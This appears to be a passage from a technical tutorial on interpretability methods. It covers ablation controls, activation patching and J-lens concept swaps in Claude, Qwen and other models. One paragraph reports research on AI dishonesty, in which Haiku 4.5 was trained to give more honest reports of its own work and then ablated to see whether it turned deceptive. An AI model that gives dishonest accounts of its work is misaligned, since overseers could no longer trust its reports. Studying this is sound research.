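### How many directions, and where

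To remove a concept from the whole computation, an experimenter has to remove it at every position and in a band of layers, because attention can fetch a copy from an earlier token and a later layer can write the concept again. Removing it at a single position or layer is more useful for finding where the model uses it. Wider ablations are more likely to damage the model in ways unrelated to the concept.

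*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows how much the result can depend on the number of directions removed. It compares Qwen, an ordinary transformer, with Ouro and Huginn, which pass the text through the same block of layers several times. Removing the J-lens direction for the concept a question was about left the answer unchanged in 72% of cases in Qwen, 71% in Ouro and 61% in Huginn. Removing an unrelated word's direction never changed an answer. In Ouro, removing the concept only during the second pass had no effect, because later passes derived it again. But they could restore only that single direction, and when the researchers removed ten, the next pass could not rebuild the rest of the J-space content. The single-direction test had therefore understated what the second pass carried.

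Narrow ablations are also likely to be incomplete in ordinary transformers. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda argues that J-lens vectors are noisy estimates of the directions a model uses, so removing one removes only a fraction of the concept. Subtracting more than the measured amount could compensate, but it would also push the activation along the erroneous part of the vector.

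### Choosing a measure

The most sensitive common measure is the KL divergence between the output probabilities before and after the ablation. If p(t) is the original probability of token t and q(t) is its probability after the ablation, the divergence is

Σ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t))

summed over the vocabulary. It registers any shift in the probabilities, including shifts that would never change what the model writes. Top-1 agreement is easier to interpret. It is the share of positions at which the most likely token stays the same.

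Top-1 agreement and KL divergence can disagree badly. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 51% and 49%, and the ablation swaps these figures. The top token changes, so top-1 agreement counts this as a disagreement, but the divergence is only 0.0008. If the ablation instead lowers the first token from 99% to 51%, the top token stays the same, so top-1 agreement misses the change, but the divergence is about 0.62.

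A task score, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, is closest to what people want to know about a model, and it suits claims about abilities. The model must do the task well before the removal, or there will be little performance to lose. The score can also miss damage, since a model may become much less sure of an answer and still give it. KL divergence suits comparisons between directions, and top-1 agreement works well for ordinary text, which has no questions to score.

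### Building a fair control

A model may fail after an ablation simply because it is sensitive to disturbance. The standard check is to remove random directions instead, but this is often a weak test. In a residual stream with d dimensions, k random directions contain on average k/d of an activation's squared length, so removing ten when d is 4,000 takes away about 0.25% of it. Experimenters choose J-lens directions that are strongly active, so removing ten of those changes the activation far more.

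A matched-norm control corrects for this. The experimenter measures the length of the change that the real ablation makes at each layer and position, then makes a change of the same length in some other direction. If u is a unit vector for the control,

h_control = h + ‖h′ − h‖ u

Changes of equal size to an activation can still do different amounts of harm. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja, 2026) compared two kinds of change in the Pythia models, rotating an activation and changing its length, while keeping the size of the change equal. Rotation raised the model's prediction error up to 42.9 times as much as changing the length did. But changing the length did more harm to subject–verb agreement, lowering accuracy by 20.4%, compared with 1.6% for rotation. A control should therefore resemble the ablation in the type of change as well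 as its size.

Anthropic's researchers built controls of this sort for an experiment on how Claude models describe experiences. The ablation removed the ten strongest J-lens directions in layers 38 to 54. The controls used other sets of directions, such as stored activations from the model on unrelated text, or SAE features. At each position, the researchers picked the one or ten directions in the set that best matched the current activation, so the control also removed something strongly present. They reduced the activation along those directions and scaled the change to the same length as the change made by the J-space ablation. To avoid removing J-space content by accident, they made one version that first removed the 16 strongest J-lens components from each stored activation, and another that used only the SAE features less aligned with the J-space.

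Another kind of control applies the same ablation to a different model. The researchers had trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles, which made its reports about its own work more honest. They then removed the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection from both the trained and untrained models. On a scale where 1 is most dishonest, the trained model's score rose from 0.07 to 0.22 while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25, so the ablation evidently didn't make models dishonest in general. A second test used 63 words and scenarios that called for deception. The trained model's score rose from 0.05 to 0.23, but the untrained model's also rose, from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the effect in that test probably had nothing to do with the training.

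Negative results also need a check, because the intervention may have been too weak to have any effect. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether the J-lens directions also carry the roles that concepts play in a sentence, such as who did something and to whom. Changing them did not alter how the models assigned roles. But on two of three models, pushing along the same directions in the same places shifted the model's answers about roles. Without this positive control, the researchers could not have ruled out that the directions had no effect on the models' output.

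### Ablating the J-space in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The broadest ablation experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* removed whatever was strongest in the J-space, rather than concepts chosen in advance. At each token position, in every layer of a chosen band, the researchers found the ten most active J-lens vectors and set the activation's projection onto each to zero. Light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers. A control removed random directions over the medium range.

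The researchers first ran the model normally, and at each position they did not remove the vectors for words among the ten most likely next tokens. Removing the vector for a word the model is about to output would obviously make that output less likely. This effect can be large. In the looped-transformer experiment, removing the direction for the answer, instead of the one for the concept the question was about, left the answer unchanged in only 53% of cases in Qwen, 19% in Ouro and none in Huginn.

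Without ablation, Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all the two-step factual questions correctly. Ablation lowered its accuracy significantly, and heavy ablation lowered it to near zero. The researchers also ablated the representations while the model processed text resembling its training data, and measured top-1 agreement, which is how often the model's most likely next token stayed the same. At most positions, the predictions changed much less than on the two-step questions.

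Some difference was to be expected, since ordinary text rarely calls for two-step reasoning. In the paper's examples of positions where the prediction changed, the model had to infer something the text didn't state, such as the topic of a clinical paper, the historical setting of a speech or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. After the ablation, the model still wrote fluently, but its continuations were generically plausible and didn't fit the context. The removed vectors often corresponded to words for the missing inference. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the effect, so the examples don't show how many of the changed predictions follow this pattern.

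The ablation removes only ten of the roughly 25 vectors that are typically active, and it spares the likely outputs. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, therefore overstates the experiment when it describes it as deleting the J-space entirely. The ablation also removes too much, because setting a projection to zero takes away everything along that direction, including contributions from overlapping representations outside the J-space. For the same reason, the spared words are not fully protected. If the ablation removes a near-synonym of the answer, the answer's own direction loses some of its content, as v₂ did above when v₁ was removed.

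### Fourteen tasks

The researchers then ran the three ablations on fourteen tasks. They expressed each score as a fraction of Sonnet 4.5's score without ablation, and included the scores of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, for comparison.

| Task | What the model has to do | Result of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Almost no loss |
| Odd one out | Pick the item that doesn't belong | Almost no loss |
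| SQuAD | Find the answer to a question in a passage | Almost no loss |
| Sentiment | Classify the feeling a text expresses | Almost no loss |
| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is acceptable English | Almost no loss |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions from memory | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Multi-hop reasoning | Answer questions with an unstated intermediate | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
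| Analogies | Complete an analogy | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Caesar cipher | Decode text in which every letter is shifted | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Translation | Translate a text | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Summarisation | Summarise a text | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Sonnets | Write a sonnet | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| GSM8K, written reasoning | Solve school maths problems step by step | Much smaller loss than with direct answers |
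| GSM8K, direct answers | Solve the same problems without written steps | Much larger loss than with written reasoning |

Performance on the first five tasks held up even under the heavy ablation. The researchers say these tasks need only shallow classification, comparison or factual recall, while the next seven require the model to recall or write something based on what it has inferred.

TriviaQA doesn't fit this explanation well. Performance on it drops, even though many trivia questions need only one fact and the same paper lists one-step factual recall among the things a model does automatically. MMLU also tests knowledge, but performance on it holds up. The format of the answer may matter as much as the reasoning. In MMLU, SQuAD and the odd-one-out task, the correct answer is in the prompt, and sentiment and CoLA need only a label from a short list. In the seven tasks where performance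 dropped, the model has to compose the answer itself.

The rule for sparing likely outputs also gives less protection in these seven tasks, because it covers only words that are likely at the current position. A rhyme planned for the end of a line isn't one of them until the model gets there. The ablation could therefore disrupt words the model is preparing to output later as well as its reasoning. Nanda raises a related concern that interventions on long, sampled texts may mostly stop a model from saying certain words, which then changes how the rest of the text develops. This objection is weaker for the two-step questions, where the answer is usually short and comes immediately. Putting the trivia and two-step questions in multiple-choice form would help to separate effects on reasoning from effects on composing answers. If the J-space matters for reasoning too, the ablation should still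 lower performance on the two-step questions.

The two versions of GSM8K allow a fairer comparison because they use the same problems. In *The Model's Inner Stage*, Goltsev (2026) estimates that performance on the version with written reasoning is roughly three times as robust to the ablation. This is probably because writing replaces some of the storage that the ablation removes. In a problem such as (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, once the model has written "21", it can use that number from its input in the next step. Each step also needs less reasoning than the whole problem.

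There is a less interesting explanation as well. Direct answers are harder, and a model working near the limit of its ability may be more sensitive to any disturbance. Removing equally large non-J-space components on both versions would show how much of the gap this explains. (A test of direct answers also has to stop the model from writing out its reasoning anyway. When Goltsev gave this arithmetic problem to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it began by proposing to solve it step by step.)

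### Why the random control matters on every task

Comparison with Haiku 4.5 shows roughly how large the losses are, but Haiku 4.5 isn't a control because it was run without ablation. To show that the J-space has a special role in reasoning, an experimenter needs to compare J-space ablations with random ablations, both on tasks where performance should drop and on tasks where it shouldn't.

*JLence*, an independent reproduction that its developer ran on a single Mac, makes this comparison on Google's Gemma-2-9b-it. The ablation removed a fixed set of 40 directions in layers 15 to 32, and the control removed a random subspace of the same size.

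| Abilities tested | Loss from J-space ablation | Loss from random ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step reasoning | 35.6% | 31.8% |
| Automatic abilities | 17.4% | 42.9% |

Ablating random directions damaged reasoning almost as much as ablating the J-space directions. The 35.6% loss therefore does not confirm Anthropic's result, and the developer concludes that the J-space ablation was not selective. However, J-space ablation damaged reasoning about twice as much as automatic abilities, while random ablation did more damage to automatic abilities, so the J-space directions did matter relatively more for reasoning. In separate tests on Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the developer chose the active directions anew for each input, as Anthropic did. Reasoning did not collapse there either, and ablating the same number of random directions did at least as much damage.

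These tests are much weaker than Anthropic's. To fit the Gemma model into memory, the developer averaged its Jacobians over only about 128 tokens, compared with 128,000 for Sonnet 4.5. A fixed set of 40 directions also can't capture how the J-space's contents change from word to word. Still, the results show that a large drop in reasoning is not enough evidence by itself, even when the ablated directions come from the J-lens.

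### Naming a concept and avoiding it

The task battery experiment removes many concepts at once, while another experiment on Claude removes one at a time and shows that the same concept can have different functions at different depths in the model.

The researchers wrote sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one that implies France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country the sentence describes or a country it does not describe. They kept the 63 items on which the model did both tasks well, giving the implied concept a probability of at least 85% in the first case and at most 15% in the second. They then removed the J-lens vector for the implied concept, either in layers 38 to 54 or in layers 75 to 92.

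Removing the concept's vector in the later layers made the model less likely to say "France", whether it was instructed to name the country or to avoid naming it. Naming therefore got worse and avoidance got even better, as one would expect if the vector there represents an intention to say the word. Removing the vector in the earlier layers hardly affected naming, but the model failed to avoid the concept about five times as often. The model apparently needs the early representation to identify which word to suppress. It can name the country without that representation, perhaps because others carry enough information about France for the later layers to produce the word.

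The researchers chose items with very few avoidance failures, so almost any disturbance would tend to produce more, and this could have created part of the result. To check, they made a change of equal size along the vector for another concept of the same category, such as a different country. It had a slight effect, significantly smaller than that of removing the implied concept. General damage also doesn't explain the whole pattern well, because it would not make avoidance worse in one band of layers and better in another. Removing "France" from all the layers at once would have combined these opposing effects and might have made the concept appear to matter little for avoidance.

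## Exchanging one content for another and measuring what follows

An experimenter who removes "France" from a model's activations can predict only that the model will do worse on some questions, which many kinds of damage could cause. Replacing "France" with "China" allows a much more specific prediction. If later layers use the representation, the model should now answer "Beijing" when asked for the country's capital. Random damage would rarely produce that particular wrong answer, so a successful swap is evidence that the model uses the representation and of what the representation stands for. The test is stronger when the question has many plausible answers. A damaged model could name any of hundreds of cities, but it is more likely to give the predicted answer by chance when asked how many legs an animal has, because only a few numbers are plausible.

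### Source, site, strength and measure

A patch involves two runs of the model. The experimenter changes the base run, using content from the source run. If P is the projection onto the subspace under test, then

h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

The exchange replaces the base run's values inside the subspace with those from the source run and leaves everything outside it unchanged. Any unintended difference between the two prompts that is represented in the subspace is carried over too. The source prompt should therefore differ from the base prompt in one variable and otherwise match it in wording, length and form of answer.

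Choosing a source is harder when several mechanisms could produce the same answer. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with short stories in which a technician goes by "they" and a customer, mentioned afterwards, goes by "she". When the model has to produce a pronoun for the technician, it will produce "they" if it retrieves the technician's pronoun, "she" if it repeats the latest pronoun, and "he" if it follows a stereotype. The researchers then wrote source stories in which two of these mechanisms produce the same pronoun. For example, if the technician goes by "she" and there is no customer, retrieval and repetition both produce "she", while the stereotype produces "he".

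For each mechanism, Trinley and colleagues trained a subspace with a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) that also learns how many dimensions to use. They measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. At the best layer, accuracy was between 60% and 100% in six models, compared with about 33% for choosing among the three pronouns at random. Each mechanism had a subspace that could flip the answer. But when they tested each subspace on the stories designed for the other mechanisms, the ones for memory and stereotype behaved alike, and only the one for repetition was clearly distinct. A successful patch shows that a subspace can control the answer, but the subspace may hold more than the intended variable, and the model may not normally use it, since a patch can also work through a pathway that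 is normally inactive.

The experimenter also has to choose where to patch. If the layer is too early, the model may not have computed the intermediate value yet, and later layers will then write the original value anyway. If the layer is too late, other components may have already read the original value. As with ablation, copies at other token positions can undo a patch that covers only some positions, so Anthropic's researchers usually swap at every position across a band of layers.

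The strictest common measure of success is whether the predicted answer becomes the model's most likely output. Some experiments require the predicted answer only to enter the top five, and others report the change in its log-probability. If a patch raises the predicted answer's probability from 0.1% to 1%, its log-probability rises by ln 10, or about 2.3, but the model will almost always give the same answer as before. Log-probabilities are therefore useful for detecting weak effects, but they can't show that a representation determines the answer unless the answer also changes.

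### The coordinate swap

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* mostly uses a kind of patch that needs no source run, because the J-lens already supplies a fixed direction for each word. Let v_s be the direction for the concept to take out, such as "spider", and v_t the direction for the concept to put in, such as "ant". Put them side by side as the columns of a matrix V. The amounts of the two concepts in an activation h are

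c = (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀh

which corrects for overlap in the same way as joint removal does. If σ(c) is c with its two entries exchanged, the swapped activation is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

For example, let v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 0.8, 5). Only v_t has a nonzero second coordinate, so 0.8c_t = 0.8 and c_t = 1. The first coordinate then gives c_s + 0.6 = 2, so c_s = 1.4. Exchanging the two coefficients gives v_s + 1.4v_t = (1.84, 1.12, 0). The 5 in the third coordinate lies outside the plane of the two directions and doesn't change, so h′ = (1.84, 1.12, 5).

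Multiplying out the formula gives a simpler way to write the change:

h′ − h = (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

In the example this is 0.4 × (−0.4, 0.8, 0) = (−0.16, 0.32, 0). If the two directions have equal length, as they do here, the swap is a mirror reflection, so it doesn't change the activation's length (the squared length is 29.64 before and after). Ablation usually shortens an activation, so a swap is less likely than ablation to disrupt the model merely by giving the activation an unusual length.

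The change in the formula is proportional to c_s − c_t, the amount by which the old concept exceeds the new one, so a swap is weak when this difference is small. If the old concept is hardly present along its J-lens direction, the swap hardly changes anything, and its failure is little evidence about whether the model uses the concept. An experimenter can compensate by multiplying the change by a factor α. With α = 2, the amounts in the example go from 1.4 and 1 to 0.6 and 1.8, so the new concept exceeds the old one by 1.2, a larger gap than the original 0.4. A larger α makes success more likely, but also takes the activation further from anything the model would produce by itself.

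### Swapping the intermediate in two-step questions

In the simplest of Anthropic's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Its most likely output is "8". When the researchers swap the model's internal representation of "spider" for that of "ant" at every token position, the most likely output becomes "6".

The researchers repeated this with 50 two-step factual prompts, picking each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate. After the swap, the model's most likely output was the answer that fit the replacement in 70% of cases on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on Haiku 4.5. With so few prompts, the gap between Haiku and the larger models could partly be chance. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often on all three models.

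Some failures probably come from the limits of the J-lens. In another set of 112 pairs, more than half involved concepts longer than one token. J-lens swaps worked much less often for these concepts, while swaps with the template lens, which has a vector for each whole word, worked about equally well at every length. The success rates are therefore better read as a lower limit on how often the answer depends on a replaceable intermediate.

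Earlier, Nanda raised the concern that an intervention may only make a model more or less likely to output certain words. In these experiments, the model never outputs the word that the researchers inserted. When they insert "ant", the model outputs "6", either because later computation derived the number of legs an ant has or because the "ant" direction already contained some of "6".

Three further examples from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* extend the result beyond recalling facts:

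- Sonnet 4.5 was about to finish a rhyming couplet with "coming fight". Swapping the planned rhyme "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The intervention thus also changed the word before the rhyme, which the model chose to suit the word it was planning.
- When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the model's answer to the Chinese word for "long".
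- A prompt told the model that its last choice, A, had made it happy or sad, and asked it to choose again. The J-lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad case. Exchanging them reversed the choice in both cases.

Nanda finds the last example particularly convincing because these words appeared at the full stop that ends the prompt, where representing a strategy would not help a model predict the next token. But these are single cases that the researchers chose to present, unlike the 50 factual prompts.

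### Ruling out a hidden copy of the answer

A swap could succeed even if the model never used the intermediate. Directions for related words overlap, so the direction for "spider" might contain a little of the direction for "8". Swapping "spider" for "ant" would then also weakly swap "8" for "6".

To test whether swapping the intermediate worked only through a hidden copy of the answer, the researchers compared it with swapping the answer itself, applying each swap in different ranges of layers. If it did work only that way, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier, as expected if the model first represents the animal and then uses it to find the number. The comparison covers only trials in which the swap succeeded, so it doesn't show how the model handled the rest.

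In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda considers a subtler alternative. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might connect champagne with a general direction for French things, separately identify that the question calls for a capital, and add the two to get "Paris". "France" would be the French direction plus a direction for countries. There would be no step from France to Paris, but swapping "France" for "China" would still change the answer by replacing the French part. If so, swapping "Paris" for "Beijing" should work about as well at the same depth. In Sonnet's middle layers, swapping the intermediates worked significantly better than swapping the answers, so Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely.

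Nanda and two colleagues got a different result when they repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swapping intermediates appeared to have a weak effect, but swapping the answers always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included too many pairs, such as France and Paris, whose directions are related in this simple way. He may be right, but then the Qwen swaps on factual questions aren't evidence of a separate intermediate step. Anyone repeating the experiment on a new model also needs to repeat the depth comparison.

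Arithmetic gives clearer evidence of ordered steps because the intermediate values are known. On (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens ranked 21 first at around layer 71 of Opus 4.5, 42 about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, only in the last few layers. In patching experiments, each value affected the answer at the depth where the lens showed it. Nanda points out that directions obtained from average differences in activations, without the J-lens, gave the same bands of layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* often failed to find such an orderly sequence in factual questions. Nanda's team could not reproduce the arithmetic result on Qwen, though the cause may have been an error in the experiment or the model's weaker abilities.

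### Splitting a concept into two parts

The swaps so far show that J-lens directions can change a model's conclusions, but not that these directions matter more than the rest of the activation. Other directions might represent "spider" equally well, in which case the J-space's small share of the variance would have no special importance. To test this, Anthropic's researchers split a probe for each intermediate into a J-space part, with about 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder, as described earlier. The result is the strongest evidence that a small part of a model's representation of a concept accounts for most of that representation's effect on the model's conclusions.

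Each probe was a difference of means, computed without the J-lens. The prompts used for each probe implied the same intermediate through different clues and asked different questions about it, so a probe for "China" should mostly reflect the country rather than any one wording. The J-space part of each probe was a sum of 25 J-lens vectors.

On 90 two-step prompts, the researchers replaced one intermediate result with another along each part separately and counted how often the answer changed to match the new result.

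| What the researchers exchanged | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The J-space parts of the two probes | 61% |
| The remainders of the two probes | 28% |
| The remainders, with the J-space part clamped | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for at most about a seventh of the variance but changed more than twice as many answers as the remainder. If the two parts are perpendicular and the J-space part has 10% to 15% of the squared length, the remainder is 2.4 to 3 times as long as the J-space part, so it wasn't too small to have an effect.

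A 28% success rate is still considerable, and by itself it would suggest that the model can use information about the intermediate from outside the J-space. The clamped condition tests this by exchanging the remainders again while holding the intermediate's J-space coordinates at their values from the unmodified run. This prevents later layers from responding to the new remainder by writing the new concept into the J-space or removing the old one. The success rate fell from 28% to 6%, or from about 25 prompts to about 5.

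Clamping the J-space part separates the remainder's direct effect on the output from its effect through the J-space. For example, let j be the J-space part and r the remainder. Suppose that a middle layer updates the J-space part to j′ = j + 0.5r, and that the output is j′ + 0.1r. Raising r by 1 then raises the output by 0.6. If an experimenter holds j′ at its old value, the same change raises the output by only 0.1, so the other 0.5 reached the output through the J-space.

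The calculation also shows why the percentages in the table aren't shares of a whole. Suppose the answer flips whenever the output rises by at least 0.5. Raising j by 1 flips it, and so does raising r by 1, so each part scores 100% and the sum is 200%. Flipping an answer shows that a change is sufficient, as in the OR circuit described earlier, and two different changes can both be sufficient on the same prompt. The 61% and 28% add up to 89%, but that doesn't mean a third component accounts for the other 11%. The 22% also isn't the share of answers that the remainder controls through the J-space, since some answers may flip only when both routes contribute.

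Clamping blocks a route, but it also keeps the old intermediate in the J-space at its original strength. The last row of the table is therefore best understood as a conflict between the remainder, which indicates one country, and the J-space, which indicates another. The output nearly always matches the J-space, but the remainder might have more influence if the J-space contained neither country.

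A difference of means also picks up everything that tends to accompany the concept, including features the model doesn't use on these questions, and all of that goes into the remainder. Almost any method that selected the influential part of the probe would therefore leave a weaker remainder. A tougher comparison would split the same probe with the logit lens or with sparse autoencoder features, at the same share of variance, to show how much of the advantage is specific to the J-space. The experiment does establish that most of the variance of a working concept has little direct effect on the answer, and that directions selected using unrelated text capture most of the part that does affect it.

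### The same split for verbal reports

In another experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they replaced the model's representation of "Soccer" with "Rugby" before it answered, the model said it had thought of rugby. The researchers also computed a vector for each concept by averaging activations on requests to talk about it and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then used 16 J-lens vectors to split each concept's vector into a J-space part and a remainder, so that they could compare the two. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance.

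With every change rescaled to the same size, swapping the J-space parts brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders and 88% for the J-lens vectors themselves. Clamping the J-space reduced the remainders' rate to zero.

The researchers also told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report any it detected. When they added the "lightning" vector to the activations on the user's message, the model reported lightning but didn't use the word elsewhere in its reply. The J-space parts of concepts were nearly as effective at producing reports as whole J-lens vectors. The remainders produced few reports, even at several times the strength.

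The gap between 59% and 5% is larger than the gap in the reasoning experiment, but it is less surprising. The J-lens finds directions that make a model more likely to say a word, and this test measures whether the model says that word. In the reasoning experiment, the model had to use a concept to arrive at a different word, and the way the J-lens is constructed doesn't guarantee that. Nanda's team found only a weak positive effect when they repeated the swap of chosen items on Qwen.

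### Using one vector with sixteen functions

If a representation works like an entry in shared memory, replacing it should change every computation that uses it, each in a different but predictable way. Anthropic's researchers tested this by replacing the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The model answered each question correctly for China. This is further evidence that the inserted vector doesn't just carry a hidden copy of the answer, since the same vector would have to contain the capital, the language and the continent, and the model would still have to select the right one.

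The full experiment covered four categories: countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four items and four functions, such as the capital of a country. Each item could be swapped for any of the other three, which gave 12 swaps per function and 192 across all 16 functions. The predicted answer became the most likely output in 76 swaps (40%), and in 101 (53%) at double strength.

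Success rates varied widely between categories. At normal strength, swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 cases. Swaps between months sometimes worked and swaps between animals rarely did, with 34 successes out of 96 for the two together. None of the 48 swaps between numbers worked. After most failed swaps, the model still gave the right answer for the original item, and the answer expected from the swap often appeared further down its list. This suggests that these swaps moved the activation in the right direction but not far enough, which would also explain why doubling the strength helped.

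Swaps succeeded more often when the original concept was strongly present along its J-lens direction, as measured by the cosine similarity between the activation and the J-lens vector. This similarity was highest for countries and lowest for numbers. The relationship between similarity and success follows partly from the swap formula. When c_s is close to c_t, the swap barely changes the activation, so a weakly present concept receives a weak intervention whether or not the model uses the J-space for it.

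*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers two explanations for the failure on numbers. The model may calculate with small integers outside the J-space, perhaps in dedicated circuits, or it may use shared representations of integers that don't line up with the J-lens vectors for the number words. Numbers in general probably don't bypass the J-space, because the J-lens tracked 21 and 42 through the arithmetic problem, and swapping two-digit numbers changed a model's answers about the length of a line. It is still unclear what happens with small integers in simple relations. Repeating the split test with probes for small integers could help to settle this. If swapping whole probes changed the answer but swapping only their J-space parts didn't, either explanation could still be true, but a weak intervention would be ruled out as the cause of the failure.

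The reuse test therefore supports a shared representation for countries but leaves it uncertain whether the other categories have one. It also measures only the model's behaviour, which doesn't show how many components read the vector directly. Sixteen functions could respond correctly to a swap because many components read the same vector, or because one component reads it and passes on a converted copy.

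### Four kinds of evidence about a component's role

The experiments in this section and the previous two give different kinds of evidence, which researchers often combine into a single claim about what a component does. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) separates the evidence into four tests and shows that a component can pass three of them and fail the fourth.

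| Test | Procedure | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablate the component and measure the damage to a task | What information the component carries |
| Decodability | Train a probe to read the task from its activation | Whether the model uses that information |
| Ablation reversal | Ablate the component, then restore its original activation in the same prompt | Whether the activation has the same meaning in other prompts |
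| Cross-prompt transfer | Move its activation into a prompt that asks for a different computation | Whether other components carry the same content |

Quirke applied the tests to attention heads, which work in parallel within each attention layer and move different kinds of information between tokens. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The tasks were arithmetic, comparing numbers, classifying numbers (such as odd or even), and answering questions about dates and clock times.

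The clock-time questions in Qwen show how different tests can lead to different conclusions. Ablating a set of five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other kind of task was 0.486. Probes could decode task information from the selected heads. Restoring the original activation of the most important head, which is in the model's first layer, repaired 82% of the damage when done at the prompt's tokens and 6% when done at the answer's tokens. From these results, a researcher might conclude that the head carries information about whether to add or subtract, which the model then uses.

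Quirke also took the head's activation from a question about adding time and inserted it into a question about subtracting time. The log-probability of the answer that addition would give rose by 1.209. This does not by itself confirm the conclusion, because the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.338 in a control where both questions required the same operation. Answers in the wrong format also became more likely. The activation carried a broad mixture of information about its prompt, not the instruction to add. This is less surprising for a head in the first layer, which receives only the tokens themselves as input.

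Other heads failed in deeper layers too. The table lists the single heads whose restoration at the prompt repaired most of the damage.

| Model and task | Layer and head | Damage repaired | Rise in log-probability of the source's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0, 0 | 82% | 1.209 (control: 1.338) |
| Llama, classifying numbers | 0, 5 | 100% | 0.001 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 8, 11 | 95% | −0.21 |
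| Llama, comparing numbers | 6, 4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 25, 12 | 102% | 0.001 |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | 8, 1 | 95% | Matched by controls |

Two sets of five heads in Mistral also failed. A small subspace of another Qwen head, which carried information about ordering, such as largest and smallest, came closest to succeeding. Adding its content in a later layer raised the log-probability of the predicted answer by 0.222, or its probability by about a quarter. But this didn't change any answers on questions where the model was nearly undecided, and a control whose source had the same answer but a different computation had a similar effect.

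Quirke ran two positive controls to check that the transfer method could detect a portable representation at all, since these failures would mean little if it couldn't. The first used a function vector, an average direction from worked examples of a task. Adding it to a Qwen prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80%. When the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task, the same vector never changed the outcome. The second control used tiny transformers trained to add and subtract modulo 10. One of the three training runs produced a compact representation of the operation. Transferring it overrode the prompt's instruction 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random control of equal size. So the method can work, but neither control shows that it would detect an instruction carried by attention heads in a full-sized model when the prompt gives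 a conflicting instruction.

In a further experiment, the direction in Qwen's residual stream that separated addition from subtraction in problems of the form (a ± b) × c was easy to decode, but adding it never made the model give the answer for the other operation. This was true in all 32 trials from addition to subtraction and all 32 from subtraction to addition. With no successes in 32 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate still extends up to 1 − 0.025^(1/32), or about 11%. Problems of the form (a ± b) + c gave the same result. The test on the multiplication problems was weaker for one of the two swaps, where the intervention hardly affected the output.

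Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about eight of the fifteen combinations of model and task, and the main experiments didn't cover MLPs or the residual stream. The results show that passing the first three tests doesn't guarantee passing the fourth, but these models may still have a portable representation of the operation.

By this standard, the evidence for the J-space is fairly good for entities such as animals and countries. Ablating it lowers accuracy on two-step questions, the J-lens can read the intermediates, and swaps using either J-lens vectors or probes built from other prompts change the answer to a specific new one. But those swaps replace what a computation is about, while Quirke tried to replace the computation itself. It may be easier to turn a question about spiders into one about ants than to turn addition into subtraction. The J-space experiment closest to Quirke's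 exchanged "repeat" and "switch", which changed what the model did with its previous choice. That test has only two possible answers, however, so it is much easier to pass than one that requires the right capital, and it would need the same-answer and same-computation controls before its results could be compared with Quirke's.

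## Tracing which later components read the representations

The swaps between countries did not show how many components read the replaced vector directly. To find out, researchers have to trace a representation from the component that writes it to the components that use it. They can intervene on one path through the model at a time or examine the weights to see which components would respond to a given direction.

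### Direct and indirect effects

The change in a model's output when a component's output is patched is the component's total effect. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) divides this into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect comes from what the component itself adds to the final residual stream. To measure it, an experimenter runs the model through all its layers, then subtracts the component's output from the final stream and adds the output it had on another prompt. The later layers have already run, so this change doesn't affect them. The indirect effect comes from the component's influence on later layers, and it equals the total effect minus the direct effect.

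Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use a network with two layers as an example. The first layer adds f₀(x) to the input x, and the second adds f₁ of everything in the stream so far:

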